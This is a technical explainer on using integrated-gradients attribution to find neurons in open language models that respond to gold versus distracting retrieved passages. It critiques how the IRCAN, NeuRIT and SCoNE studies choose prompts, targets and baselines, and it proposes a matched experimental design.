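# Attribution methods for finding the neurons with which language models process relevant and distracting context

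## Background: neurons, retrieved documents and the question attribution answers

A language model that answers questions from retrieved documents can answer incorrectly because of one passage even when another contains the right answer. Attribution methods score how much each component of a neural network contributes to a particular output. Since 2024, researchers have used these methods to look for individual neurons that respond to useful passages and others that respond to unhelpful ones, hoping to make models harder to distract.

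In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) asked Falcon-3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, which film has the song "On the Road Again". The prompt contained a passage explaining that a producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* had approached Willie Nelson to write the song for that film. A second passage then said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". When the second passage was a milder one about other Nelson songs in other films, the model answered "Honeysuckle Rose". Another language model had generated the misleading passage for this purpose, but ordinary search engines also return many natural ones.

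### Retrieved passages, useful and otherwise

Retrieval-augmented generation joins a search system to a language model, so that the model can use facts its training data lacked or that have changed since. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts. A retriever compares the question with every passage in a collection and picks the closest matches. In the common "dense" version, a neural network turns the question and each passage into vectors, and the retriever ranks passages by how closely their vectors align with the question's. The language model then receives an instruction, the top few passages and the question, and writes an answer. In the *SCoNE* experiments (Kim and Park, 2026), for example, the model gets five 100-word chunks of Wikipedia per question.

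A passage can closely match a question without helping to answer it. Cuconasu and colleagues point out that if someone asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse, a passage on the colour of Joséphine's horse will match very well but be of no use. A question used in *Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between relevant, distracting and irrelevant passages. It asks which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. A passage dating *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846 is relevant because it supports the answer, though a full comparison also needs the other magazine's date. A passage about a different magazine called *Arthur*, founded in 2002, is a distractor because it is on topic and even contains a founding date, but does not support the answer. Passages on autism therapy or on how much sunlight the Earth reflects are irrelevant.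 Researchers call a passage "gold" when a dataset's makers have marked it as the one that supports the answer.

Many papers call any context that lacks the answer "irrelevant", even though such contexts can differ greatly in how they affect a model. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object to this usage in *Llama See, Llama Do*, using the question of which continent Greece is on. "Messi is a football player" and "Greece is in Asia" both lack the correct answer, but nobody would expect them to harm the model's answer equally. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B completes a sentence about Greece's continent with "Europe" with high probability. After the true sentence "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia", its most probable completion is "Asia".

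Amiraz and colleagues tested seven open models on questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries. They first looked for passages that led a model to give an answer even though the passage contained none and the prompt told the model to abstain in that case. Adding one such passage beside the gold passage, which does contain the answer, lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Model size gave limited protection, as the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. They also found that unhelpful passages near the top of the search ranking distract more than those further down, and that a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, makes the unhelpful passages at the top more distracting. Better search may therefore return fewer unhelpful passages while making those that remain more distracting.

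Irrelevant passages do much less harm than distractors. Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents could improve accuracy by up to 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced that gain in the original setup but traced much of it to the setup, which cut answers off after 15 tokens and encouraged refusals. With a proper chat format, a longer limit and a plainer instruction, 14 random documents lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points in all five models tested. The harm from distractors did replicate in the original setup, where a single distractor lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 56% to 46% or less. *UTILMEM* (2026) reports a comparable result for stored conversations, where similar but unhelpful sessions degraded answers faster than unrelated ones did, even with all the needed evidence still in the prompt.

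Distracting context harms the strongest current models far less. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy on images of three retrieved pages from long documents with their accuracy on the gold pages alone. Where the three pages included all the gold ones, GPT-6 Astra and two Claude 5.5 models lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 26, and in most of those errors the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Neuron studies need access to a model's internal values and gradients, so they cannot use the strongest closed models. The three central studies in this line of work used open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, for which distraction is still a serious problem.

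### What counts as a neuron

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. The layer adds both outputs to the vector it received, as *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) describes. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A feed-forward layer at the position where the answer begins can therefore use only the information from a retrieved passage that attention has carried there.

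In older models such as BERT, the feed-forward part consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, follow earlier work in treating it as a kind of memory. The first matrix holds a set of "keys", and the layer computes how well the incoming vector matches each one. The nonlinear function turns each match score into a number called an activation. The second matrix holds one "value" vector per key. The layer multiplies each value vector by its activation and adds up the results. BERT's base version turns a vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 activations, then back into a vector of 768 numbers.

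Llama and Mistral models use a gated version of the feed-forward layer, as *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) notes. Two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection, replace the first matrix of the ungated version. The layer passes the gate result through the nonlinear function and multiplies it, number by number, with the up result. A third matrix, the down projection, holds the value vectors. A neuron is one coordinate of the multiplied list, which is the input to the down projection. Its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The sign alone doesn't determine whether the neuron helps or hurts the answer, because the effect also depends on the value vector and on how later layers process the result.

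Llama-3-8B has 14,336 such coordinates in each layer. Kim and Park count them separately by layer, since coordinate 500 in one layer has no special connection with coordinate 500 in the next, which gives 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. Each neuron has 12,288 weights, which form a row of the gate projection, a row of the up projection and a column of the down projection. A neuron takes a new value at every token position, so scoring neurons requires choosing where in the text to measure them. Dai and colleagues used the position of the blank that BERT had to fill.

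### What an attribution score measures

An attribution score is defined for a particular neuron, input and output. It estimates how much of the change in the output is due to the neuron's activation moving from a reference value to its value on this input. In the film example, the output could be the probability of "Honeysuckle Rose", and the reference could be the neuron's activation on the question without the passages. Suppose adding the passages raises the activation from 0.5 to 3. The score is positive if this increase raises the probability of "Honeysuckle Rose", negative if it lowers it, and zero if nothing downstream depends on the neuron, however much its activation changed. The same neuron on the same prompt may have quite a different score for another output, such as the probability of "Smokey and the Bandit II".

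Activation alone cannot show which neurons influence the answer. It measures only how strongly a neuron responds, and some neurons respond strongly to almost any text. Dai and colleagues selected about four neurons per fact, once by activation and once by attribution, and checked how many reappeared for facts of an unrelated type. On average, nearly two of the four neurons reappeared when selected by activation, compared with almost none when selected by attribution.

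Attention weights describe a different part of the model. An attention weight is a number that sets how much one token position draws on another. Attention weights can show that the model drew heavily on the second passage while writing its answer, but they do not identify feed-forward neurons or show whether the material drawn from that passage raised or lowered the probability of the answer.

An intervention is the most direct of these measurements. The researcher sets a component to another value, runs the model again and records how the output changes. Niu and colleagues set selected attention heads, the parallel units within the attention part, to zero, which removed much of the model's tendency to favour words from the context. Doing the same for each of 458,752 neurons on hundreds of prompts would take an enormous number of runs. Gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes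 with each activation, take much less computation, because one backward pass through the model computes them for many neurons at once. Attribution methods therefore build their scores from gradients. But these scores only estimate a neuron's effect, so researchers still have to check how well they agree with the effect of actually changing the neuron.

### From stored facts to retrieved context

Dai and colleagues looked for neurons linked to facts that a model had memorised in training. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, scored each neuron for its contribution to "Dublin", and kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact. They called these knowledge neurons. In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to context instead of memory. Their motivating case was LLaMA-2-7B, which still named China as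 the most populous country when the prompt stated that India had overtaken it. They supposed that some neurons specialise in processing context, "akin to knowledge neurons", and scored each neuron by its change when context was added to the question. Their test material always treats the context as right and the model's memory as wrong, so it makes sense to strengthen neurons that favour whatever the context contains. This is not safe with retrieved passages, as the *Smokey and the Bandit II* example shows.

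Two later studies, which share a senior researcher at Hanyang University, adopt the IRCAN score and try to address this. Lee and colleagues, whose method NeuRIT first appeared in April 2026 as Neuro-RIT, argue that a model needs to abstain when the passages hold nothing useful and to extract the evidence when it is mixed with noise. They score neurons once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, separate out the neurons that rank highly under both, and use the resulting groups to decide which parts of the model to retrain. Kim and Park, in September 2026, put gold passages and distractors into the same prompt, as happens with a real retriever. They object that a neuron may score highly under IRCAN just because it responds to any retrieved text. They therefore also require its score to vary between questions, and then amplify the few neurons that pass. This variation is an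 indirect sign of selectivity, though, because a score can change between questions for reasons unrelated to which passage is gold.

### The steps of the procedure

The studies differ in detail but follow mostly the same sequence of steps, and a weakness in one step affects the later ones.

1. Choose the inputs to compare. To find neurons that respond to context, researchers need a prompt with context and one without. To find neurons that respond to distractors, they need passages that really are distractors.
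2. Choose the target output, such as the probability of the correct answer. This fixes what a neuron's contribution is a contribution to.
3. Choose a baseline, the reference value from which to measure each neuron's change, and compute the scores. The three studies use integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from the baseline to the actual value.
4. Cut the ranking down to a set. A score describes one prompt, so researchers set thresholds, count which neurons recur across many questions, and decide what to do with those that appear under more than one kind of context.
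5. Test the scores and the set by ablation (setting neurons to zero or to a reference value) or by activation patching (giving them their values from another input). Randomly chosen neurons serve as a control.
6. Amplify or retrain the selected neurons and measure the answers, with useful passages in the prompt and without them. This tells whether the selection has any practical value.
7. Decide what the results show about mechanism. Better answers after an edit are compatible with several accounts of what the neurons do in the unedited model, and choosing between those accounts takes evidence of its own.

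## Choosing the passages to compare and the output to explain

Mining data are the examples on which researchers score neurons. IRCAN, NeuRIT and SCoNE used very different mining data, so "context-aware" means something different in each study.

### What each study compared

Shi and colleagues needed cases where the context and the model's memory point to different answers, so they used three datasets. MemoTrap contains proverbs with changed endings. In one example, the context is an instruction to write a quote ending in "returned", and the question is the opening "Long absent, soon". The model should write "returned" instead of the usual "forgotten". COSE_KRE and ECARE_KRE contain multiple-choice questions. Their creators took a wrong option for each question, had ChatGPT write an explanation supporting it, and then treated that option as correct. One question asks where you would find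 magazines alongside many other printed works. According to the context, doctors' offices provide magazines for waiting patients, so "doctor" counts as right and "bookstore" as wrong.

Because the context is always correct in this design, it can find neurons that move the answer towards the context but cannot show whether they would also move it towards a distractor. In MemoTrap the instruction contains the target word, so a neuron that simply makes words from earlier in the prompt more probable would score well. Niu and colleagues found that language models do give higher probability to words that have appeared in the context. Even a random word could become 10 to 100 times more probable, though from a very low starting point.

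Lee and colleagues compared a relevant and an irrelevant passage for each of 389 questions, the most that the memory of a single GPU allowed. They took the questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. To choose the passages, they used the retriever SPLADE-v3, which scores documents largely by the words they share with the question. They treated the top-ranked document as relevant and a document with a score of zero as irrelevant.

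Documents that score zero are irrelevant but hardly distracting. The paper shows seven of them, two from the mining data and five from a training example, and all seven come from the Wikipedia articles on autism and albedo (the share of sunlight that a surface reflects). Lee and colleagues took documents that tied at zero in retrieval order, which may explain the repetition. The full set may be more varied. If it isn't, the repetition is a problem for the next step, which keeps the neurons that score highly on the most questions. A neuron that responds to medical text could recur in the irrelevant condition just because the autism article does. In the relevant condition, a neuron tied to one subject would rarely recur because the subject changes with each question.

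Lee and colleagues also repeated the mining with Contriever, a retriever that compares vectors instead of words. The retrained model's average accuracy hardly changed (65.75% against 66.28%). This suggests that the final result does not depend on the retriever, but leaves open whether the selected neurons respond to relevance or to particular texts.

The relevant condition has a different weakness: the top-ranked document may not contain the answer. For the question about *Arthur's Magazine* and *First for Women*, the top-ranked passage is about *Arthur's Lady's Home Magazine*, a later periodical that began in 1852. The start date of *Arthur's Magazine* is in the second-ranked document. By the definitions used here, the top-ranked passage is a distractor, but it was used as the relevant passage. Other examples are sound, such as a passage that places the Oberoi Group's head office in Delhi,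 paired with a question about where that office is. Because HotpotQA questions usually need two pages, a single passage will often give only part of the support.

Kim and Park used the first 100 training questions of HotpotQA, in the version that supplies two gold passages and eight distractors per question, and put all ten passages into one prompt. Adding distractors lowered accuracy in a separate test on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The unedited model answered 81.0% correctly with the two gold passages alone, 79.2% with two distractors mixed in and 75.2% with eight.

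The weakness here is that each neuron gets one score for the whole prompt. If its activation rises when the prompt includes the ten passages, the cause could be the gold passages, the distractors or just the large amount of text. Kim and Park reduce this problem somewhat by scoring neurons by their effect on the probability of the correct answer and keeping only those with positive scores. This should exclude a neuron through which distractors make a wrong answer more likely, but a neuron that reacts to any document and helps the model give a short factual answer can stay in. Part of a neuron's score may also come from a change of instruction, because the prompt with passages includes an instruction to extract relevant information from them, while the prompt without passages includes only an instruction to answer briefly.

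After selecting five neurons, Kim and Park measured each one's average activation with two gold passages, with one gold passage and one distractor, and with two distractors. In four of the five, the mixed prompt gave a value between the other two. The clearest case fell from 6.85 to 6.39 to 5.89 as distractors replaced gold passages, but in two neurons the whole range was under 0.03. This is some evidence that the neurons' activation varies with the mix of passages. However, the comparison does not include randomly chosen neurons, many of which might show a similar gradient, and it measures only activation, not the effect on the answer. A stronger design would use the contrast between gold and distracting passages to choose the neurons.

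### Which passages distract most

Amiraz and colleagues measure how distracting an unhelpful passage is by giving the model the question with only that passage and telling it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is 1 minus the probability of that output. With an effect of 0.9, the model has a 90% chance of answering when it should abstain. Since the model might also answer from memory, they use the measure mainly to rank passages for the same question.

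Being on topic does not make a passage very distracting. Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage for each question:

- a passage on a closely related topic
- a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different
- a wrong answer that the passage denies
- a wrong answer that the passage presents as uncertain

For Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertain statements were the most distracting of the four on average, and the related-topic passages were the least. Top search results are also very distracting, but for about 48% of questions some other method produced a more distracting passage than reranked retrieval did. When a gold passage was also present, passages with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, at most about half as much as passages with an effect above 0.8 did in the same model.

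Models mostly agree on which passages are more distracting, but not on how distracting they are. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had an effect of 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. Researchers should therefore measure how distracting a passage is on the model whose neurons they are studying.

Some passages that lack the answer can help a model give it. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its likely continuations included "love" and "football". When they added a sentence before the prompt stating that Russia's primary language is Russian, "Spanish" became the most likely continuation. False statements tended to do the opposite, and distracted models more than true ones did. If researchers define distractors only by the absence of the answer, their set may include passages that help the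 model as well as passages that mislead it.

Newer benchmarks distinguish between kinds of distractor. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) uses three grades of unhelpful passage: repeated filler sentences, random Wikipedia passages, and hard passages, which a keyword search finds for the question but which lack the answer. It varies the share of hard passages to measure how much of the total loss in accuracy comes from the first 10%. *MUDDLE* (2026) also separates on-topic distractors from random ones, using whole documents with images as well as text. NeuRIT's zero-score documents are most like the random Wikipedia passages. SCoNE's mining prompts always contain eight distractors, so they cannot be used to find which neurons respond when the first one is added.

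### Probability, loss or the difference between two answers

As their target output, Shi and colleagues and Kim and Park use the probability of the correct answer. To get probabilities, the model first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The probability of a token *a* with logit z_a is

P(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all tokens *k*. A neuron can therefore raise the probability of the correct answer either by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens.

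Suppose that in the film example "Honeysuckle" and "Smokey" each have a probability of 0.30, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.40. A neuron that adds 1 to both logits raises the probability of "Honeysuckle" from 0.30 to 0.40, so it gets a positive score, although it does not help the model choose between the gold passage and the distractor. A score based on the logit difference, which is the logit of "Honeysuckle" minus the logit of "Smokey", would be zero. This distinction matters because models tend to favour any word from the context. None of the three studies uses a logit difference. A logit difference has the drawback of needing a specific wrong answer, which some distractors do not suggest.

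Loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, P, so its gradient is the gradient of P divided by −P. Loss therefore gives far more weight to cases where the model gives the correct answer a low probability. At P = 0.01 its gradient is 100 times as large as that of the probability, and at P = 0.9 only 1.1 times. This matters most when researchers average scores over many questions, and less when they rank neurons within each question, as all three studies do. Using loss also reverses the sign of the scores, so a neuron that helps the correct answer gets a negative score. Lee and colleagues write their formula with a probability but describe the computation as using the loss. If they did use the loss, they would have to reverse the sign before taking the highest scores. Otherwise they would select neurons that make the target answer less likely.

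Most answers have several tokens. The probability of "Honeysuckle Rose" is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of each later token given the ones before it. Researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, and they can divide by the number of tokens so that answers do not get larger losses just for being long. The first token of this title carries most of the information, since little else is likely to follow "Honeysuckle". But "Arthur's Magazine" and "Arthur's Home Magazine" begin the same way, so to compare them a researcher has to put the shared beginning into the prompt and measure the first token that differs. Scoring a whole answer also requires combining a neuron's scores from several positions or choosing one of them.

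### NeuRIT's YES/NO question

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem of long answers by making the target a single label. Each prompt contains a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and the model should reply YES if the answer follows from the passage and NO if it does not. However, the neurons that matter for judging a proposed answer may not be the ones that matter for finding an answer.

The procedure can also mistake a neuron that favours one label for one that detects relevance or irrelevance. Lee and colleagues describe the target as the correct label, which under the prompt's rule is YES for a supporting passage and NO for one about autism. A neuron might push the model towards NO, with its activation rising by the same amount whenever the prompt includes a passage, whatever the passage is about. It would get a positive score with the autism passage, where the target is NO, and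 a negative score with the supporting passage, where the target is YES. If YES and NO are the only options, P(NO) = 1 − P(YES), so a neuron with the same effect in both prompts gets two scores of equal size and opposite sign. The procedure would then select it as a neuron for irrelevant context, even though it does not distinguish between the passages. In the same way, a neuron that favours YES could be mistaken for one that detects relevance. The design makes these errors possible, but it is unclear how many of NeuRIT's neurons are of this kind.

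All four examples printed in the paper list the gold answer as 0, which stands for YES, including the two with passages on autism and albedo. If Lee and colleagues computed the scores this way, the target was the same in both conditions and the confusion of labels disappears. But YES is the wrong reply to the autism passage, so a high score there would mark a neuron through which an irrelevant passage leads the model to accept an unsupported answer, whereas if the target was NO, it would mark a neuron that helps the model reject that answer.

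The other results do not show which reading is right. The two conditions produced largely the same candidate neurons, which is expected if the target was YES in both, but could also happen if the neurons raise both YES and NO above all other tokens. The later training does not help either, because either kind of neuron might be reasonable to train when teaching a model to abstain.

Reversing the question in half of the prompts, so that YES means the answer does *not* follow from the passage, would remove the ambiguity. A neuron that only favours YES would then get positive scores in one half and negative scores in the other. Shuffling the options in multiple-choice data such as COSE_KRE would likewise give mixed scores to neurons that favour a particular letter.

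### A matched design

A better comparison would keep the passages the same and change only which of them is relevant. The passages on *Arthur's Magazine* (1844–1846) and *Arthur* (founded in 2002) would work for this. Timothy Shay Arthur edited the first magazine, and Jay Babcock co-founded the second. Each passage can be the gold passage for one question and the distractor for the other:

| Question | First passage | Second passage | Target |
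|---|---|---|---|
| When did Timothy Shay Arthur's magazine start? | 1844 magazine | 2002 magazine | logit of 1844 minus logit of 2002 |
| When did Timothy Shay Arthur's magazine start? | 2002 magazine | 1844 magazine | logit of 1844 minus logit of 2002 |
| When did Jay Babcock's magazine start? | 1844 magazine | 2002 magazine | logit of 2002 minus logit of 1844 |
| When did Jay Babcock's magazine start? | 2002 magazine | 1844 magazine | logit of 2002 minus logit of 1844 |

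All four prompts contain the same text apart from the question, so their length and topic match, and both years always appear. A neuron that favours 1844, or nineteenth-century subjects generally, gets positive scores when the question is about Timothy Shay Arthur's magazine and negative scores when it is about Babcock's. A neuron that favours the first passage gets a positive score only when that passage is gold, and a neuron that raises both years equally scores zero. To get a positive score on all four prompts, a neuron has to favour the year that answers the question. It might still pick out that year by matching the editor's name, so other pairs should include distractors that repeat the question's wording.

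Researchers would need to check each pair on the model they are studying. The measure used by Amiraz and colleagues can show whether each passage distracts the model from the other question. Amiraz and colleagues also discard any candidate distractor that contains the correct answer, or that an entailment model, which tests whether one text implies another, classifies as supporting it. In this design the entailment check is more useful than searching for the answer's words, because a good distractor may mention the correct answer without supporting it. If a collection has no suitable pair, a language model can write one. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) gives a prompt that asks for a plausible document on the problem's topic that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The language model that writes the distractor should also rewrite the gold passage, so that style does not reveal which passage is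 gold.

For an irrelevant condition, researchers can replace the distractor with a passage of equal length from another pair, using each passage only once so that no article recurs. The replacement should also contain a year, which becomes the wrong answer in the target. Prompts with no gold passage need a separate ranking of neurons and a different target, such as the logit of an abstention minus the logit of the distractor's answer. One hundred pairs in the table's format would make 400 prompts, about half of the 778 that Lee and colleagues scored.

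## Computing a neuron's score with integrated gradients

After choosing the prompts and the target output, researchers convert each neuron's change in activation into a score. IRCAN, NeuRIT and SCoNE use the same formula, adapted from a method for scoring a network's inputs. The formula can be read as moving one neuron from its reference value to its actual value while everything else stays fixed, or as moving a whole layer of neurons together. The same neuron can get very different scores under these two readings.

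### Integrated gradients for inputs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) is about measuring how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the input's value is a simple way to do this, but it fails where the output has levelled off. In the paper's example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

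Integrated gradients avoids this by using the gradients all the way from a baseline to the actual input. Let F be the output, x the actual input and x′ the baseline. A straight line connects x′ to x, and the point a fraction α of the way along it is x′ + α(x − x′). The score of the i-th part of the input is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the first factor is the line's length. In the example, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the length of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

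Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no experiment that would tell a bad attribution method apart from a model that behaves oddly. They therefore argued from axioms, properties that they think an attribution method should have:

- Completeness: the scores of all parts of the input add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one part and give different outputs, that part gets a nonzero score. A part on which the function does not depend gets zero.
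- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute it.
- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others', its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two parts never changes the output, and they have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal scores.

They also claimed that only "path methods", which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy the main axioms, and that the straight line is the only single route that respects symmetry. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. The theorem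 doesn't apply to neural networks because a network's output can fall as an input rises, so some scores have to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom. Roughly, the axiom is that if raising any part of the input can only raise the output, no part may get a negative score.

These results support the straight line as a reasonable choice, but researchers studying neurons still have to decide where the line starts and which activations to move along it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each uniqueness result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

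### The version for neurons

Dai and colleagues applied the method inside the network by treating a neuron's activation as if it were an input. They moved it from zero to its actual value. Shi and colleagues replaced the zero with the neuron's activation on the question alone. Their procedure for one neuron and one example has four steps:

1. Run the model on the question alone and record the neuron's activation, v_q.
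2. Run it on the context and the question together and record the new activation, v_cq.
3. Keep the prompt with the context, but set the neuron to 20 evenly spaced values, v_k = v_q + (k/20)(v_cq − v_q) for k = 1 to 20. At each value, compute the gradient of the correct answer's probability P with respect to the neuron's activation.
4. Average the 20 gradients and multiply by v_cq − v_q.

As a formula, the score is

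(v_cq − v_q) × (1/20) × Σ ∂P/∂v at v_k.

Suppose that adding the passages raises a neuron's activation from 0.5 to 3. The 20 values are then 0.625, 0.75 and so on up to 3. If the average gradient is 0.04, the score is 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.1, or ten percentage points of probability.

Shi and colleagues write the derivative with respect to v_cq, the end of the path, but they presumably mean the derivative at the intermediate value, which is how Lee and colleagues, and Kim and Park, write it. Taken literally, their notation would multiply each gradient by k/20, because shifting the end of the path by one unit shifts the k-th point by only k/20 of a unit.

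Shi and colleagues argue that the scores accurately reflect each neuron's importance because integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance is a weaker guarantee for neurons than for inputs, because it ensures equal scores only for networks that have the same neurons and compute the same function from them onwards. Replacing a neuron with two copies, each with half the original value vector, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but each copy gets about half the original score and may drop out of the ranking. How far sensitivity carries over to neurons depends on whether their activations are varied separately or together.

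### One neuron at a time or a whole layer

Suppose first that a single neuron moves while the prompt and all the other neurons in its layer stay as they are, with later layers recomputing their activations as usual. The probability P is then a function of one number, v. Integrating a function's derivative between two points gives the difference between its values there, so

(v_cq − v_q) × ∫₀¹ P′(v_q + α(v_cq − v_q)) dα = P(v_cq) − P(v_q).

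The score is therefore exactly the fall in probability when the researcher resets the neuron to its question-only value. On this reading, IRCAN's formula measures the effect of an intervention indirectly. The researcher can get the same score without gradients or approximation error by running one forward pass with the neuron intact and one with it reset. The intact run can be reused for every neuron.

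If all the neurons in a layer move together, each neuron's gradient depends on the current values of the others. By completeness, the scores then add up to the layer's total effect, which is P with the actual activations minus P with the whole layer reset. This differs from the full effect of adding the context, because the context still reaches the answer through attention and the other layers when one layer is reset.

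In this joint version, a neuron can score zero even though resetting it changes the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example, though they use it to make a different point. Their function outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, where x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ goes from 0 to 3. Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets the whole score of 1 and x₂ gets zero. But resetting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Shi and colleagues describe sensitivity as a guarantee that a neuron gets a nonzero score if changing it alters the prediction. The axiom guarantees this only when no other neuron changes, and in that case the two forward passes are enough to compute the score.

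### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose that in the film example two neurons, a and b, both respond to the passage about *Honeysuckle Rose*. Each has an activation of 0 on the question alone and 1 with the passage. The probability of the right title is

P = sigmoid(−2 + 6a + 6b),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With both neurons at 0, P is 0.119. With either one at 1 it is 0.982, and with both at 1 it is 0.99995.

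Moving a alone, with b fixed at 1, gives it a score of 0.99995 − 0.982 = 0.018, and b gets the same score when moved alone. Moving both together changes P by 0.881. The two neurons affect P identically, so each gets half of that change, or 0.440, which is about 25 times the score from moving a alone.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.018 is how much the answer depends on a while b is still present, and the 0.440 is a's share of their combined effect. The numbers differ because the neurons are redundant: either one is enough to make the right title very likely, so losing one hardly matters. They also differ because of saturation, where the output levels off and makes gradients misleading. With b at 1, P is already close to its maximum, so a can add little.

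Using a logit instead of a probability as the target removes part of this problem. The quantity inside the sigmoid, −2 + 6a + 6b, is linear in a and b, so each scores 6 whether they change separately or together. For this reason, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, scored neurons on outputs taken before the final conversion to probabilities. A logit difference between the right title and the distractor's title has the same advantage.

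Redundancy inside the network remains, however, and can reverse a ranking of neurons. For example, an output could equal min(a + b, 1) + 0.2c, where neurons a, b and c each go from 0 to 1. If each neuron moves alone while the others stay at 1, a and b score 0 because each can replace the other, and c ranks first with 0.2. If all three move together, a and b score 0.5 each and c still scores 0.2, so c ranks last. If several neurons respond to the same distractor in the same way, scoring them one at a time could miss all of them. Scoring them jointly would find them, but resetting any one afterwards might change very little.

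Saturation also affects comparisons between questions. Suppose that for a harder question the −2 in the first formula is −8, while the neurons and their weights stay the same. Moving a alone then gives a score of 0.863 instead of 0.018, while the joint score rises only from 0.440 to 0.491. Kim and Park select neurons partly by how much their scores vary between questions. If they scored neurons one at a time, some of that variation would come from how close the model already was to certainty.

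### Which version the studies used

Read literally, the formulas in all four papers, including the one by Dai and colleagues, describe changing the value of a single neuron. They define P as the answer's probability when that neuron takes a given value, and no other neuron appears in them. But the running times reported in two of the papers make it very unlikely that the researchers computed a separate path for each neuron.

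Dai and colleagues took 13.3 seconds on average to score the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. BERT's base version has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons. Changing each neuron separately, with 20 steps per prompt, would take 6.6 million gradient computations, or about 500,000 per second, far more than their V100 GPUs could do with this model. Changing all the neurons in a layer together would take 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 computations, or about 160 per second, which is realistic.

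The same reasoning applies to IRCAN. Shi and colleagues report that processing COSE_KRE with their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, took less than 18 hours on one A100 GPU. That model has more neurons than the 458,752 of Llama-3-8B, so using a separate path for each neuron would take over 9 million gradient computations per question. Finishing even one question in 18 hours would require more than 140 of these computations per second, and the dataset has hundreds of questions.

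So both groups almost certainly moved many neurons at once, though it is unclear from the papers whether they moved whole layers or some other grouping. Lee and colleagues and Kim and Park took the score from IRCAN, and probably the grouping too, but their equations do not specify the grouping either. Until the researchers clarify this, it is safest to treat the scores as shares of a joint effect. On that reading, a score of 0.1 does not mean that removing the neuron would lower the answer's probability by 0.1.

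### The token position

Computing the activations v_q and v_cq also requires choosing a token position. Inputs to models such as Llama, unlike those to BERT, have no blank to mark where the answer goes, and the method sections of the IRCAN, NeuRIT and SCoNE papers don't specify a position.

The last token of the prompt is the most natural choice for these models, because the model predicts the first token of the answer there. It also exists in both prompts, with and without the context. For example, if both end with "Answer:", the last token of each is the colon. The open-source software *knowledge neurons*, which replicates the BERT study and also covers GPT models, uses this position by default. When the answer has several tokens, it computes the gradients once per token and averages them.

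Most other positions are harder to use. The question-only prompt does not contain the tokens of a retrieved passage, so a neuron has no v_q at those positions. The tokens after the passage appear in both prompts but at different distances from the start, so researchers have to match them by hand.

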